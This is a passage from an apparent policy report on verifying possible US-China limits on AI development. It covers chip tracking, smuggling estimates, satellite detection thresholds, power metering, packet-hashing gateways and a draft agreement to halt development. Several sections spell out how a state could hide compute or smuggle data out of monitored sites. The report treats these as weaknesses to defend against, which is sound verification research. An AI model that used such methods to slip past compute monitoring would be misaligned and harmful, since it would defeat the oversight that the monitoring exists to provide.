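In *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, a Sandia National Laboratories report, Camp and Bachman (2025) identify three political obstacles: commercial competition, disagreement about the role of the United Nations, and different values. China wants the UN to lead and stresses national sovereignty, while the Biden administration stressed democracy and human rights. Camp and Bachman expected the difference in values to matter less under Trump. Of the three, only competition is a large obstacle to comparing biological tests, because scientists can agree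 on how to run a trial without agreeing on who should govern AI.

Camp and Bachman also found that unofficial dialogues had too few engineers and scientists. They cite a count of eight US-China dialogues on AI between 2022 and early 2024, only two of which focused on the safety of frontier models. Most participants in such talks came from foreign policy or the military. They propose using American national laboratories as hosts, including Sandia's Cooperative Monitoring Center, which worked with Russian scientists on arms control in the 1990s.

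The centre's experience is relevant, but Camp and Bachman are recommending their own employer, and Beijing is unlikely to accept an American nuclear weapons laboratory as the "neutral third party" they describe. Singapore would be easier for both sides to accept. It has already hosted scientists from American and Chinese companies, and its institute knows how to run a joint test.

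## Finding chips and data centres from outside

Unlike comparing biological tests, checking a limit on AI development requires each government to know at least roughly where the other keeps its AI chips. A government can learn some of this without the other's consent. Satellites photograph large data centres, much as they once photographed missile silos, companies describe their purchases to investors, and local authorities publish building permits. Intelligence agencies can also use informants and intercepted messages. How much these sources reveal depends mostly on the size of the site.

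### From the lithography machine to the data centre

An AI chip passes through very few companies' hands before it reaches a data centre.

| Stage | What happens | Who does it | What someone could count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography | Machines print the finest circuit patterns with extreme ultraviolet light | ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only maker of these machines | Machines delivered |
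| Logic | Factories make the circuits that do the arithmetic, on discs of silicon called wafers | TSMC, in Taiwan, has about 90% of advanced production | Wafers |
| Memory | Factories stack memory in layers, so that it can supply data fast enough | SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, Micron in the United States | Stacks of high-bandwidth memory |
| Packaging | A plant joins logic and memory into one chip | Mostly TSMC | Finished chips |
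| Sale | Designers sell the chips, often through companies that assemble servers | Nvidia and AMD; Google and Amazon design chips mainly for themselves | Deliveries and revenue |
| Installation | Operators put the servers to work | Mainly Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle | Buildings, power and cooling |

Memory and packaging are the best stages of production at which to count AI chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) explains that manufacturers produce both almost exclusively for AI, whereas advanced logic also goes into phones and personal computers. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest American designers of AI chips used only about 12% of the world's advanced logic in 2025, so someone counting logic wafers would have to separate AI chips from everything else. A count at the packaging stage would also give about eight weeks' notice before the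 chips ship.

Chips are harder to count after they are sold. Nvidia reports revenue when it delivers to its immediate customer, which may be a server assembler, and the chips may not start running in a data centre until weeks or months later. They can change hands several times before then.

The United States could count chips more easily than China could. Most of these factories are in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States, so the US government could probably get the figures by asking. China would have to rely on companies close to its rival or send its own officials, and an inspection of a TSMC plant would be hard to arrange while the two governments disagree about Taiwan.

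### Three ways to lose control of compute

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, start from the rule that wherever there is enough computing capacity to break an agreement, someone must be monitoring it. They work for the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit, and compared eight proposals for verifying or enforcing AI agreements. Their rule divides the work into three tasks:

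1. **Preventing escape from monitored sites.** Chips in a monitored data centre must not do forbidden work. Inspectors and instruments would watch them, and if doubts remained, the operator could cut the power.
2. **Preventing uncontrolled acquisition.** Every new chip must go from the factory to a monitored site. If tracking failed, governments could halt production, because so few factories can make these chips.
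3. **Detecting hidden capacity.** Inspectors must find the chips that already existed when the agreement began and that their owners did not declare.

Existing proposals concentrate on the first task, but Koopmanschap and Barten expect the third to fail first. As algorithms improve, developers need less compute for a dangerous model, so a smaller site becomes enough for a violation. For the first two tasks, shutting down the site or the factory is a last resort that works at any scale. The third has no such last resort, because nobody can shut down a site they haven't found. Small sites also employ fewer people, leave fewer records and are harder to pick out because more sites look like them. A 2023 estimate cited in their paper puts the number of data centres worldwide at 335 to 1,325 above 10 megawatts and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts.

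If governments tracked every new chip, they would have to search for hidden ones only once, at the start. Any chips they missed would then age without being replaced, although better algorithms would partly make up for the ageing hardware.

The ranking assumes that governments have fully implemented each solution, and it leaves out legal and commercial obstacles. It also doesn't cover how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. Without an agreement between the two countries, the second task may be more urgent, because large numbers of chips already reach China illegally.

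### What outsiders have found so far

Epoch AI searches open sources to locate AI chips and identify their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it had located 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips and traced 15.7 million to the companies that owned them. These chip counts are in H100-equivalents. The 15% comes from an earlier count, when Epoch AI covered only 13 large American sites and put the world total at about 15 million. By September 2026, it covered an estimated 44% of global AI compute across 86 sites, according to its *AI data centers*. Coverage nearly tripled, which suggests that the early figure was low both because people had done little searching and because chips were hidden.

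It is easier to find out who owns chips than which building they are in. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* relies on company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports of large purchases, and does not try to establish which country the chips are in. Of the 4.5 million H100-equivalents that it had not traced to a named company, about 1.1 million belonged to Chinese companies as a group and the rest to smaller or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of this remainder, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. They treat that figure as an upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster, but it is a very loose limit, since a cluster that large would be about two thirds the size of Colossus 2, the largest known data centre.

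Satellite images are a useful check on companies' claims. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared announcements with images of a site in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, and of xAI's first Colossus site in Memphis, and found inconsistencies. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study computing and AI policy, have been more sceptical, because images don't show how many chips are inside a building or what kind they are. To estimate the capacity of Huawei's Horinger site, for example, Epoch AI needed company disclosures and information on chip availability as well as satellite images. But an observer who only wants to know whether a large undeclared site exists doesn't need an exact chip count.

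### How small a site can satellites find?

According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites can reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. A site that size needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on such a small building. Smaller data centres can use the same sort of equipment as a hospital or hotel.

The evidence for this boundary is thin. It comes from one open-source project by Joshua Clymer, whose classifier recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in his sample and missed all four below it. The largest of those four had a capacity of 3.2 megawatts, so the classifier was not tested on sites between that size and 10 megawatts. Intelligence agencies may also do better than an outside researcher. But the 10-megawatt figure assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out a government hiding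 sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think sites at the upper end of that range would be difficult to conceal.

To see how much this matters, suppose a government had a hidden site with 10,000 H100s. Each chip has a peak of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at 16-bit precision, a common choice for training. (The figure of 2 × 10¹⁵ used earlier was for less precise arithmetic.) At 40% of that peak, the site would perform

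10,000 × 0.4 × 10¹⁵ = 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second

A training run of 10²⁵ FLOP would then take about 29 days, and one of 10²⁶ FLOP about 290 days.

| Size of training run | Time on 10,000 H100s | Time on 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 290 days | 29 days |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 8 years | 290 days |

Satellites can support a high ceiling on training compute but not a low one. Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training above a fixed amount of compute. One sets the ceiling at 10²⁴ FLOP, another at 10²⁵ and two at 10²⁷. With a ceiling of 10²⁷, a single site near the limit of satellite detection poses little threat, because it would need eight years to exceed the ceiling. A government that wanted to exceed it sooner would need closer to 100,000 H100s, which are much harder to hide. With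 a ceiling of 10²⁴, the same small site could finish a forbidden run in three days, probably before anyone had begun to investigate.

A ceiling of 10²⁶ is in between. A 290-day run leaves time for an employee to report it or for an analyst to notice an odd pattern of purchases. But in the earlier example with fast AI progress, cheating had to be discovered in under six months, so investigators would have to find the site before the run was about 60% complete.

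This margin would also shrink quickly. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, as assumed earlier, then in two years the hidden site could train an equally capable model in 32 days. Developers are getting better at spreading a training run over many smaller sites, which makes satellite images less useful. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that whistleblower programmes and records of who has held each chip could still work in that case.

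One suggested hiding place is the seabed, where cold water would cool the chips. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines whether a state could train a frontier model there on 100,000 H100-equivalents. It concludes that only a rich state could, that it would take a lot of money and time, and that it would make sense only if secrecy mattered more than efficiency. The main obstacle is maintenance. When Meta trained one of its models on 16,384 H100s, faults interrupted training about once every three hours, and technicians can't easily replace a cable under water.

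China has commercial underwater data centres, but they are far too small for the training run in the study. A partly submerged one off Shanghai was running at 2.3 megawatts in May 2026, and the training run would need 150 to 200. Teague and colleagues found that a finished underwater site might escape detection, but its construction and upkeep would be much more visible. They consider hidden sites on land more likely. Many of their numbers are rough, but that conclusion seems safe because a government that wanted to cheat would have cheaper and easier options than building underwater.

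### Smuggled chips and Chinese chips

Smuggling makes any estimate of China's compute very uncertain. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, in violation of American export controls, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate would be about a third of China's total compute.

The researchers estimated the total in two ways, from cases of chips that left legitimate supply chains and from the number of dealers on the Chinese grey market. Known allegations add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. To estimate the total from these, they had to guess what share of diversion becomes known, and their middle guess was about a quarter. Most of the allegations are unproven. In the largest case, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5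 billion worth of Nvidia hardware to a company that sent servers on to China.

Investigators can find discrepancies by comparing import records with a physical count of chips. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, according to reporting that Epoch AI quotes, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at the company's sites. This does not prove that the other 50,000 went to China.

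Public trade records alone reveal much less. C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, used them to identify 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that reached Hong Kong and mainland China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. Together they were worth about $13.4 million, roughly 0.5% of the value in the Supermicro case. C4ADS thinks its findings almost certainly understate the trade.

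China's own chips are a separate problem, because American officials can't count them at TSMC. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s. Much of the logic comes from SMIC and much of the memory from CXMT, both Chinese companies. About half of this year's chips probably use slower memory instead of high-bandwidth stacks, so an observer who tracked only the stacks would miss those chips. If outsiders overlooked 2% of Huawei's output, they would miss the equivalent of 17,600 H100s, more than the hidden site in the worked example contains.

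Koopmanschap and Barten are confident about tracking new chips because TSMC and a few other firms dominate production. An agreement with China, though, would also have to cover SMIC, CXMT and the Chinese plants that package their products. Those factories are few and large, which would make tracking easier, but foreign governments would need Beijing's permission to count anything inside them.

Together, these gaps make estimates of China's total computing power very uncertain. Chinese companies owned about 1.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips. Adding the range for smuggling gives a total of about 1.4 to 2.7 million. If Beijing declared 1.6 million, Washington would have no good way to show that the figure was false, even if another million existed, enough for a hundred hidden sites of 10,000 each.

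### What declarations and inspectors would add

If each government declared its large data centres to the other, listing the location, power supply and number of chips at each, analysts could compare the list with satellite images and sales records instead of searching a whole country. An undeclared site would also be a violation in itself, so the government that found it would not have to prove what the chips there had been computing.

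The two governments could begin by exchanging lists of their AI sites above 10 megawatts. Each can probably find most of the other's sites already, so the lists would give away little. They could also adopt the SALT I promise not to deliberately hide things from each other's satellites. Most American compute would be easy to list, because five companies own over 70% of the world's total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026).

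China's list would be harder to complete honestly. Beijing would hesitate to declare smuggled chips, because American prosecutors could use the information to find the suppliers. Washington could promise not to use declarations this way, but that would be an awkward concession for an administration that tightened its chip controls in November. Without such a promise, the first Chinese declaration would probably leave out the chips that are hardest to find by other means.

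To check the lists, someone would have to count chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend following chips through the supply chain instead of relying on searching for secret data centres. They describe two ways to confirm where chips are, of which physical inspection is the simpler. Operators register their chips, inspectors visit and look for a random sample of them, and cameras record any removals between visits. If an operator declared 100,000 chips and secretly moved 1% of them, inspectors who looked for 300 at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. Scher and Thiergart consider this technically feasible today, and see political consent to the visits as the main obstacle.

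The other way is to time how long each chip takes to answer servers in known places. A server sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret digital key. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that arrives 10 milliseconds after the message was sent must come from within about 1,000 kilometres. The operator can delay the reply, but that only makes the chip seem farther away. This reveals less than a visit does, because the other government learns only the chip's rough position. However, anyone who extracted the key could make a different device answer in the chip's place.

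In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought that location checks that could withstand a determined state were at least two years away. In 2026 their employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published a *Summary* of their report that still describes current chip security as inadequate against a well-resourced attacker. MIRI wants governments to be able to halt AI development, so it has no obvious reason to understate what verification can do. Scher and Thiergart also discuss adding a small secure processor to existing chips, which they thought might take one to two years to develop and another year to manufacture and install. Someone would have to find the existing chips first, and each government would have to trust that the other had not tampered with the device. Physical counts are therefore the safer basis for an agreement before the end of 2028.

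## Checking what a declared data centre computes

Counting the chips in a declared data centre doesn't show whether they are running models or training them. Governments would therefore have to agree on specific claims about each site and find ways to test them. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, a post by a hardware engineering firm, gives three examples:

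- The site only runs finished models and does not train new ones.
- The model it runs is one that has passed agreed tests.
- A training run follows the code and data that the developer declared.

The prover is the government that must show a claim is true, and the verifier is the government that checks it. Under a US-China agreement, each country would be the prover for its own data centres and the verifier for the other's.

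The claim about the approved model is the easiest to test, because a verifier can ask the same model the same question and compare the answers. Showing that a site only runs models is harder, because the verifier has to rule out every other kind of computation there. Training is the hardest to check, because a run can use months of computing to produce a single file.

### Six layers of evidence

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Mauricio Baker and four colleagues divide verification into four questions: whether the declared work happened as described, whether it followed the rules, whether the declared site did anything else, and whether there are undeclared sites. A verifier who answers three of these perfectly can still miss a violation, because a cheating party has to get past only the weakest check.

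They describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle help with all four questions.

| Layer | How it works | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | The chip signs a record of its own work | Which code and data it used | The verifier has to trust the chip |
| Network taps | Devices sample the data that passes between chips or servers | Whether the traffic fits the declared work | Tapping every link would mean redesigning hardware next to the chips |
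| Analogue sensors | Meters record power use, heat or other emissions, and trusted chips re-run samples of the work | Roughly how much computing took place | Wide margins of error |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations to the verifier in confidence | Anything that the staff know | A small, loyal group can keep quiet |
| Interviews | The verifier questions staff within agreed limits | Stories that don't match | Some people lie well |
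| National intelligence | Agencies use spies, intercepts and hacking | Potentially anything, without the prover's consent | Uncertain, hostile, and hard for third parties to confirm |

The layers are useful together because they miss different things. A power meter shows roughly how much computing a site did, but not what it was for. Re-running samples of the declared work confirms that it was real, but does not detect extra work. If the declared work was real and used nearly all the power, little was left for anything else.

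The layers that rely on people also protect the technical ones. A government that wanted to tamper with sensors or slip a compromised design into a chip factory would need engineers' help, and any of them might reveal the plan. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. Those are old models, and as AI agents take over more of the engineering, fewer people will know what a developer is doing.

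The six layers add less protection when the same cause can defeat several of them. Suppose three layers each miss a violation half the time. If they fail independently, all three miss it one time in eight. But if the same security service has vetted the staff, coached them for interviews and kept foreign spies away, all three could fail together nearly half the time. A sound scheme needs at least one layer that doesn't depend on people and one that doesn't depend on new technology.

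### What a power meter can prove

Measuring power is attractive because every operation uses energy and a verifier can meter the supply cable without having to trust the chips. But the energy an operation uses depends on the precision of the arithmetic, the numbers being processed and the voltage, all of which the operator controls. An operator could do the declared work with less energy than the verifier expects and use the rest for hidden work.

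Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, work out how much this could conceal. Leaving aside cooling and other overheads, the energy limit on hidden work, as a share of the site's capacity, is

h × (r_high − r_low) / r_hidden

where h is the share of capacity that the declared work uses, r_high and r_low are the most and least energy that a declared operation could plausibly take, and r_hidden is the least that a hidden one could take. If the declared work fills half the site, costs between 1.0 and 1.4 units per operation, and hidden operations cost 0.5, the meter can't rule out hidden work equal to 40% of capacity. More honest work gives more cover, because h is larger, although it also leaves the chips less free time.

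They then measured real values on Nvidia A100s, an older AI chip. In the worst case, a verifier with only a power meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the chips' capacity. (The figure can exceed 100% because the hidden work may use less precise arithmetic, which runs faster.) This upper bound is cautious, but a schedule designed to evade the meter could still hide at least 41%. When the verifier could also re-run the declared work under known conditions, and the operator faced other restrictions, the bound fell to 5.9%.

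So power readings alone are weak evidence, but they are fairly good in combination with other evidence. Even a hidden share of 5.9% could matter at a large site. With 100,000 H100s, that share could complete a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP in about 20 days. The calculation assumes that the meter is perfect and that the declared work took place.

Patterns in the power supply might also reveal what kind of work a chip is doing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites software that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy from power use, network traffic and similar signals, but the operators in those tests were not trying to disguise anything. Researchers have begun to study the harder case of disguised training. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) cites recordings from Nvidia H200s that include training hidden among work declared as serving users.

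### A gateway that needs no shared trust

A result computed in secret is of limited use if it can't leave the building. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, therefore propose checking whatever crosses the site's boundary. Their design is for data centres that answer users' questions. It would work as follows:

1. **Close the site.** The chips can reach the outside world only through cables that pass through a gateway.
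2. **Tap every link.** The site decrypts each incoming question and passes it through the gateway to the chips. The answer goes back the same way.
3. **Clean the packets.** Data travels in packets, each with a header that works like the writing on an envelope. The gateway overwrites the parts of the header that the sender could choose freely and releases packets on a fixed schedule, so that neither can carry a hidden message. The replacement numbers have to be random, and neither side can be allowed to choose them. Each side's device therefore commits to a number before it sees the other's, and the gateway uses a combination of the two.
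4. **Send only hashes.** A processor that the verifier trusts computes a hash of each group of packets. Only the hashes go to the verifier.
5. **Split the light.** The hashes leave on an optical fibre with a passive splitter, a component that divides a beam of light and contains no electronics. The splitter gives the prover a copy of everything the verifier receives, so the prover can recompute the hashes and confirm that nothing else is leaving. The verifier uses another splitter to confirm that the prover's equipment has not altered them.
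6. **Keep the records.** The prover stores the questions and answers behind every hash.
7. **Challenge at random.** The verifier picks some of the hashes, and the prover sends the matching records to a sealed facility.
8. **Recompute.** Computers in the facility run the declared model on the same questions, rebuild the packets and hash them again. If the new hash matches the old one, the record was honest. Only the verdict leaves the facility.

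Suppose each packet carries one token and each hash covers 150 packets. If the site sends an answer of 120 tokens and then one of 70, the first hash covers the whole first answer and 30 tokens of the second. The prover would have to produce both answers to meet a challenge to that hash. Each hash must cover a reasonably long stretch of text, because a verifier could work out a very short passage by hashing every possibility.

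A major advantage of this arrangement is that each government can use its own chips. Neither the United States nor China would have to trust the other's electronics, because each could watch the other's output through glass. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper published by MIRI, applies the same idea to a whole verification system. The system separates the fast chips that re-run the work from the simple ones that compute hashes and control what data leaves. Its fallback is zero-knowledge proofs, which show mathematically that a computation was correct without revealing its data, but these are not yet practical at this scale.

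Storing the records would be cheap. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a site with 100,000 chips could produce 200 million tokens a second and would have to store at most 1,260 petabytes a year. The hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the site's cost.

### How many checks are enough?

The verifier can't re-run everything, since that would take a second data centre as large as the first. It can check a random sample instead, as inspectors did with missiles under New START. If the prover has misreported a share p of its records, k checks find at least one false record with probability

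1 − (1 − p)^k

If the prover has misreported 0.1% of its records, 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one.

| Share misreported | Checks for a 95% chance of detection | The same share of a 100,000-chip site |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 1,000 chips |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 100 chips |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 10 chips |

For a given share p of false records, the number of checks needed doesn't grow with the site, because each draw has the same chance of hitting a false record whether the site produced a million records or a trillion. But the same share represents more computing at a larger site, so catching a fixed amount of misuse takes more checks. A verifier would need about 30,000 checks to catch the misuse of 100 chips at a site with a million chips.

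The formula also depends on several assumptions:

- The prover has to commit to its hashes before it knows which ones the verifier will pick.
- Every output must pass through the gateway, because the verifier can't sample a record that doesn't exist.
- The records must represent similar amounts of work. Otherwise, one false record could conceal a large computation.
- Recomputation must always expose a false record. If it does so only half the time, 3,200 checks find 0.1% misreporting with a probability of 80% instead of 96%.

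Honest records might also fail a check. If faults made one honest record in 10,000 look false, 3,200 checks would have a 27% chance of producing at least one false alarm. The governments would need to agree in advance how many failures justify an accusation and how the prover may explain them.

### What the design leaves unsolved

Exact recomputation is the most urgent technical problem. Computers round off after each step, so they can get slightly different totals when they add the same numbers in a different order. In a busy data centre the order keeps changing, so a model occasionally picks a different word. A verifier that tolerates small differences lets the prover hide information in them. In the worst case that Cankaya and colleagues consider, a site with 200,000 chips could smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days.

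This problem looks solvable. In April 2026, DeepSeek published software that makes a frontier model's calculations repeatable, reportedly with little loss of speed. The prover would also have to log details such as which questions the chips processed together. Other researchers accept small differences and try to limit them. The protocol in *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) uses hashes to show that nobody has altered a record, then accepts a recomputed result that falls within a set tolerance of the original. That is reasonable for a company's customers, but a hostile government could exploit the tolerance.

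The choice of hardware for the sealed facility is a political problem, because the simplest way to get identical results is to use identical chips. To check an American data centre, China would want the facility to have the newest Nvidia chips, which Washington refuses to sell to China. To check a Chinese one, American verifiers would need Huawei chips that they don't trust. The governments could keep the facility on the prover's soil under joint guard, or the prover could convert its code to run on the verifier's chips. Software could also imitate the original chips, but an expert whom Baker and colleagues interviewed put the computing overhead at around 10,000 times, so this would suit only very small samples.

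The gateway is poorly suited to checking training because very little data leaves the site during a run. Under the usual proposal, the developer saves the model's weights at regular intervals and records the data used in between. The verifier picks some of the intervals, re-runs the training from the weights saved at the start of each, and compares the result with the weights saved at the end. If a run of 10²⁶ FLOP had 10,000 intervals, checking 300 of them would take 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or nearly three months on 1,000 H100s. That is affordable but slow. Developers might also be able to fake a training history, and researchers have not found a complete defence against this.

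The gateway can't prevent hidden work inside the site either, only make it hard to get the results out. A stolen model is a large file, which makes it easier to stop than the answer to a research question, which can be a single yes or no. Cankaya and colleagues accept that nobody can block every bit, and they rely on other checks to detect hidden computation, such as whether the declared work kept the chips busy. If a site used only 60% of its capacity for declared work, it would need to explain the other 40%.

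Finally, someone has to make sure that the gateway is the data centre's only connection to the outside. The prover owns the building and could install a hidden cable or transmitter, which would defeat the scheme. Inspectors could check the plans and watch the construction, as the IAEA does with nuclear plants, and then rely on seals and cameras. Cankaya and colleagues deliberately leave this task to others. It might be the hardest part in practice, because the verifier would be trying to stop a government from communicating with its own equipment in its own country.

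### Why rivals may never trust the same chip

A simpler method would be to have the chips themselves report what they run. Many processors already have secure boot, which lets a chip start only with approved software. Some AI chips also support confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted while a program runs and produces a signed statement identifying the program. With both, a chip could certify that it had run a particular model on particular data without revealing either.

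This works between parties that mostly trust each other. The nonprofit OpenMined, Britain's AI Security Institute and Anthropic ran a test in which each party inspected the code before running it on private data that the others never saw. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) considers the technology good enough for commercial models but thinks it might be foolhardy to rely on it against a determined American or Chinese attack.

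There are good reasons for that caution. In 2020 researchers, one of them a graduate student with a laptop, broke a certified Intel security module. Designers usually can't fix a hardware flaw after manufacture, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Chip companies also have commercial reasons to put speed ahead of security.

Even if the engineering improved, the chip's maker or the maker's government might have hidden something in it. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in its H20 chip, which the company denied. Such suspicions are very hard to disprove. In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues point out that nobody can fully verify the structure of a finished cutting-edge chip without destroying it. American officials would have the same doubts about a Huawei chip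 that certified its own compliance.

Ansari suggests a lower standard, which requires only that tampering leave evidence, not that it be impossible. Even a powerful state can't secretly modify thousands of chips one at a time, so inspectors could check a random sample. This argument is persuasive for tampering after manufacture, but it doesn't help against a backdoor in the original design, which would be in every chip. Ansari considers such a backdoor the more serious threat from a state.

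New chip features would also arrive too late for an agreement before the end of 2028. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, then another four years before enough of the new chips are in use.

### What exists today

Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that governments could not yet verify rules on data-centre computing, but could do so within a few years if they made a serious effort. They thought that engineers could design, build and install devices outside the chips in perhaps as little as several months of focused work. Ansari was more cautious in April 2026 after sorting 20 mechanisms by readiness. Ansari found that on-site inspection was the only verification method governments could use immediately, while proof of training and on-chip meters still needed research and development.

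| Method | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Inspectors, seals and cameras | In use under other agreements, though not for AI |
| Power metering | In use for billing; laboratory tests as a defence against cheating |
| Confidential computing | On the market; not proven against a hostile state |
| Recomputing a model's answers | Prototype in progress |
| Gateway with passive splitters | Design, with a partial software simulation |
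| Recomputing samples of a training run | Research |
| New meters inside chips | Design |

The simulation of the gateway handled about 39 megabits a second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100,000. Other engineers have already built equipment that cleans packets at full speed, which makes this gap less worrying. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months.

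Amodo is one of two companies that have gone beyond papers and started working with hardware. It is building a pilot that combines network taps with recomputation on a rack of Nvidia H200s, and is also working on packet hashing, power analysis and ways to prove that a computer's memory is empty. Amodo links this work to an appeal on 28 July 2026, in which leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for pacing automated AI development.

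The other project is a trial at a government-funded research institute. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a plan to fit two servers, containing 16 H100s in total, with equipment to check where the chips are, how the operator uses them and which model they have loaded. The institute's specialists will try to defeat the system. They will set the tests without showing them to the company in advance, and the results will be public even if the system fails. The project is due to last 18 months. According to its *AI Infrastructure Field Guide*, the company also offers researchers free space for experiments in a commercial data centre in Sunnyvale, California, but does not guarantee AI chips.

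The independent attack is the most valuable part of the European trial, because most other evidence comes from people testing their own designs. One of the trial's targets, estimating computing from power use with an error of no more than 10%, shows how far the technology has to go. At a site with 100,000 chips, a 10% error equals the output of 10,000 chips, about as many as a site could hold before satellites would reliably find it. Lucid Computing says that its own system is "not a treaty-grade verification stack" and that nobody has solved how to scale up from two servers to 100,000 chips. It also reports that Amodo's review of the field rated the security of recomputation servers, the installation of taps and physical security as not on track. Attack tests on recomputation had not started.

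Developers have commercial reasons to help with part of this. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, Anthropic has committed to a prototype of "provable inference", which would sign a model's answers so that others could trace them to a particular set of weights. This would help a company's customers as well as a foreign verifier, because both want to know whether they are dealing with the model that passed the tests.

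Each country could therefore plausibly have a single trial site by the end of 2028, but a system that covers whole fleets of data centres is implausible by then because the serious effort that Harack and colleagues had in mind has barely begun.

### Could inspectors manage without the machines?

Human inspectors could do some of this work now. They could confirm that a site matches its plans, that nobody has added cables, and that a hall of chips is switched off. They could also question staff.

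Inspectors are much less able to check what running chips compute. If a hidden training run took 30 days and inspectors made ten surprise visits a year, the chance of at least one visit during the run would be about 58%, and the operator might be able to stop the run before the inspectors got in. Even inside, they would see only racks and cables unless the operator showed them the software. Harack adds that people remember what they see, whereas both sides can inspect a checking program in advance and make sure that it reports only its verdict.

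Inspections would work better if the site's layout made cheating difficult. Large training runs normally need very fast links among thousands of chips, while a trained model can answer questions using a much smaller group. A site that promised to run models but not train them could do without fast links between those groups, and inspectors could check the cables. Scher and Thiergart explored such limits. Developers can increasingly spread training out, however, which weakens this check as it does satellite searches. Ansari cites start-ups that have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet links. Those models are small by frontier standards, so restricting cables would still make cheating slower and more expensive, but probably by less each year.

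Inspection can therefore partly replace the new technology for verifying that a site only runs models, but it can't show which model the site runs or what went into a training run. Sites that only run models are thus the best place for the joint test of inspection methods suggested earlier. At one such site in each country, built without the fast links, inspectors could seal the racks and check the cables. Engineers from both countries could then install a gateway and try to defeat it.

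## Limits on AI development and how they would be enforced

A trial site could show that the United States and China can check a promise about AI. They would give up the most by promising to cap, slow or halt AI development. A compute cap would ban training runs above a set number of FLOP. A pacing agreement would slow the improvement of models, especially where AI systems do the research. A halt would stop developers from making general-purpose models more capable, though people could keep using the existing ones.

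### A draft agreement for a halt

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a draft agreement of fifteen articles to halt the development of superintelligence. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, who wrote it at MIRI, think that nobody should build superintelligence until researchers know how to control it, which might take decades. Their draft limits training by size because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

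| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | The developer opens its code and data to review, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

These limits are very low. DeepSeek trained its 2024 model V3 with about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times the ceiling, and training the trillion-parameter model in the earlier example would take 120 times the ceiling.

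Within 120 days, each country would have to move every group of chips above 16 H100-equivalents (worth about $500,000 in 2025) into declared data centres. Owners would keep their chips and could use them remotely. Sixteen H100s would need about two years to reach the banned level, so smaller groups pose little threat at first. But the smallest group that satellites can reliably find is about 600 times larger than the 16-chip limit, and Scher and colleagues admit that searching may become quite difficult below 100 chips.

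Inspectors would monitor the declared sites continuously. If they could not tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch the chips off. Each country would also accept up to 20 challenge inspections a year at suspected sites and give inspectors access within 24 hours.

The weakest part of the draft is its procedure for approving these inspections. An Executive Council must approve each one by consensus, and its only founding members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory or a finding that it had broken the agreement. The Chemical Weapons Convention, the model for this part of the draft, gives an accused government no such veto.

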